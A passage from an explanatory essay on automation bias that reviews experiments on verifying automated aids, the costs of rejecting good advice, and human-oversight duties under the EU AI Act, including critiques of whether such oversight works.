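Managers often respond to an automation error by telling people to verify what the aid reports, or by adding a second person. Skitka tested both remedies in a second experiment with the gauges and waypoints, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other work. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

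The crews also received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of six |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, and learned about the two errors | 2.59 |

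Neither the word "Verify" nor the second crew member made a detectable difference. Training affected commission errors, but no measure affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This makes sense if people miss unreported events because they aren't looking, since a student who intends to verify every instruction has nothing to verify when the aid gives no instruction.

Skitka concluded that learning about the errors worked better than an order to verify, but the evidence for that is weaker than it appears. The report gives an F statistic of 12.80 for the effect of training, while its averages and standard deviations imply about 3.8. That is still enough to show that students who learned about the errors did better than those told only that they could verify. However, the difference between students who learned about the errors and those ordered to verify (averages of 2.59 and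 3.31) could easily be due to chance. Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

The result for pairs is more convincing. Crews missed about 31% of the events that the aid did not announce. If two people had watched independently and each missed 31%, the pair would have missed only about 10%, and the experiment could have detected a difference that large. The partners evidently did not act as independent checks. Each may have left the watching to the other, or the multiplication problems may have occupied the second student. Skitka reports that a companion study at NASA with two-pilot crews found the same kinds of error, but it did not test pilots working alone for comparison.

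Accountability worked better in the laboratory. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Unlike an order to verify, accountability gives people a reason to look at the gauges even when the aid gives no alert, and it lets them decide when a check is worthwhile.

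The result was less clear for professionals. In the 1998 simulator study in which every pilot who received a false fire message shut down the engine, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The instruction may have had little effect because airline pilots are already accountable for their decisions.

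### When people reject good advice

Most of these experiments count how often people accept wrong advice. A remedy can look successful on that measure merely because people accept less advice of every kind. Let *a* be the proportion of advice that is right, *b* the fall in the rate at which people accept wrong advice and *g* the rise in the rate at which they reject right advice. The remedy reduces errors overall only if

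(1 − *a*) × *b* > *a* × *g*

If an aid is right 90% of the time, a remedy reduces total errors only if it lowers acceptance of wrong advice by more than nine times as much as it raises rejection of right advice. A warning that cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% will therefore cause more errors than it prevents if it also raises rejection of right advice by more than about 2 percentage points. If the aid is right 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.2 points. This calculation treats both errors as equally serious, but a remedy that leads a dispatcher to add a few minutes of flying time may well be worth it if it avoids one dangerous route.

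Professionals reject good advice often enough to matter. In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) recorded how air traffic controllers solved conflicts between aircraft and later replayed each controller's own solutions, disguised as advice from software. The controllers rejected about a quarter of them. Some rejections may not show distrust of software, because a conflict usually has several good solutions and a controller may prefer a different one on another day. But they show that a rejection is poor evidence that the advice was bad.

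In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not, on average, improve radiologists' diagnoses from chest X-rays, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these habits, it would usually be better to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them share it.

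This finding conflicts less than it seems to with the mammogram experiment, in which radiologists followed many wrong suggestions. People can give an aid too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong, because they have no good way to tell which suggestions are wrong. Lowering trust across the board would lead people to follow fewer wrong suggestions, but they would also give even less weight to good ones. Confidence figures and checks that take less effort are more promising because they could help people accept right advice as well as reject wrong advice.

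Kahn and colleagues give a military example of the opposite risk. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, Aegis, the ship's combat system, had rightly classed the plane as civilian, but sailors under extreme stress did not believe it. The Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship. The crew seems to have misread the display at least as much as they distrusted it. If so, they needed a display that made the climb obvious more than they needed greater trust in the system.

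### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article describes as the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

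Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Under a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act allows exceptions in policing, border control and asylum where the law considers this check disproportionate.

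These duties do not yet apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, most of which would have applied from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

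The Act doesn't directly cover some of the fields where researchers first studied these errors. Aviation has its own safety law, which must take the Act's requirements into account but doesn't apply Article 14 directly, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. For military AI, Kahn and colleagues point to a non-binding political declaration that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It calls for training that reduces the risk of automation bias.

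### Whether a duty of oversight can work

Smith, McCoy and Layton had already doubted that keeping a person "in the loop" would work as a "safety valve" for a brittle program. The legal scholar Ben Green made a broader case against relying on this safeguard in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't do what most of them require. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can justify using a flawed system by pointing to the person who supervises it.

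The supervisor may also take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs responsibility for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An operator with a minute to decide and no independent source of information can't provide much oversight, even if the law clearly assigns them that role. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was close to that position.

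Article 14 partly answers these objections because it places duties on the designer as well as the supervisor. It requires a system that people can oversee effectively, and a program that hides its reasoning and data and leaves no time for a check would arguably fail that requirement. The demand for awareness of automation bias also has some value, since it resembles the training that reduced commission errors by a third in Skitka's experiment, though that training did not reduce omission errors. The rule for biometric matches requires separate verification, whereas Skitka's pairs watched the same screen together. Two people who don't know each other's answers might be more independent than those pairs, although both would still see the match that the software proposed.

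A company could still comply by putting the word "Verify" beside every recommendation, giving staff an hour's course and recording that a person approved each decision, though the evidence suggests these measures are useless. The record would prove little, since approvals look the same whether or not anyone read the request. A rule requiring a minimum number of overrides would be worse, because people could meet it by rejecting good advice.

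People can catch some errors, but the rate varies. In Manzey and colleagues' first 2012 experiment, 57% of students with an aid rejected its wrong diagnosis, while only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers rejected a dangerous command. A regulator therefore has to measure oversight in a particular workplace to know whether it is effective there. Green similarly proposed that, before adopting a system, agencies should have to show that people can perform the required oversight.

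Airport security software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a harmless bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. An employer could similarly measure how often people catch an aid's errors by planting a known error among its recommendations and withdrawing it before anyone acted on it. The employer would also need to count how often people rejected correct recommendations, to avoid rewarding those who reject everything. Planted errors take up staff time. They also make errors more common, so people may watch more carefully than they would without the tests. This would benefit an employer that runs the tests permanently, but a regulator that tests only during a yearly visit would overestimate how well people usually oversee the aid.
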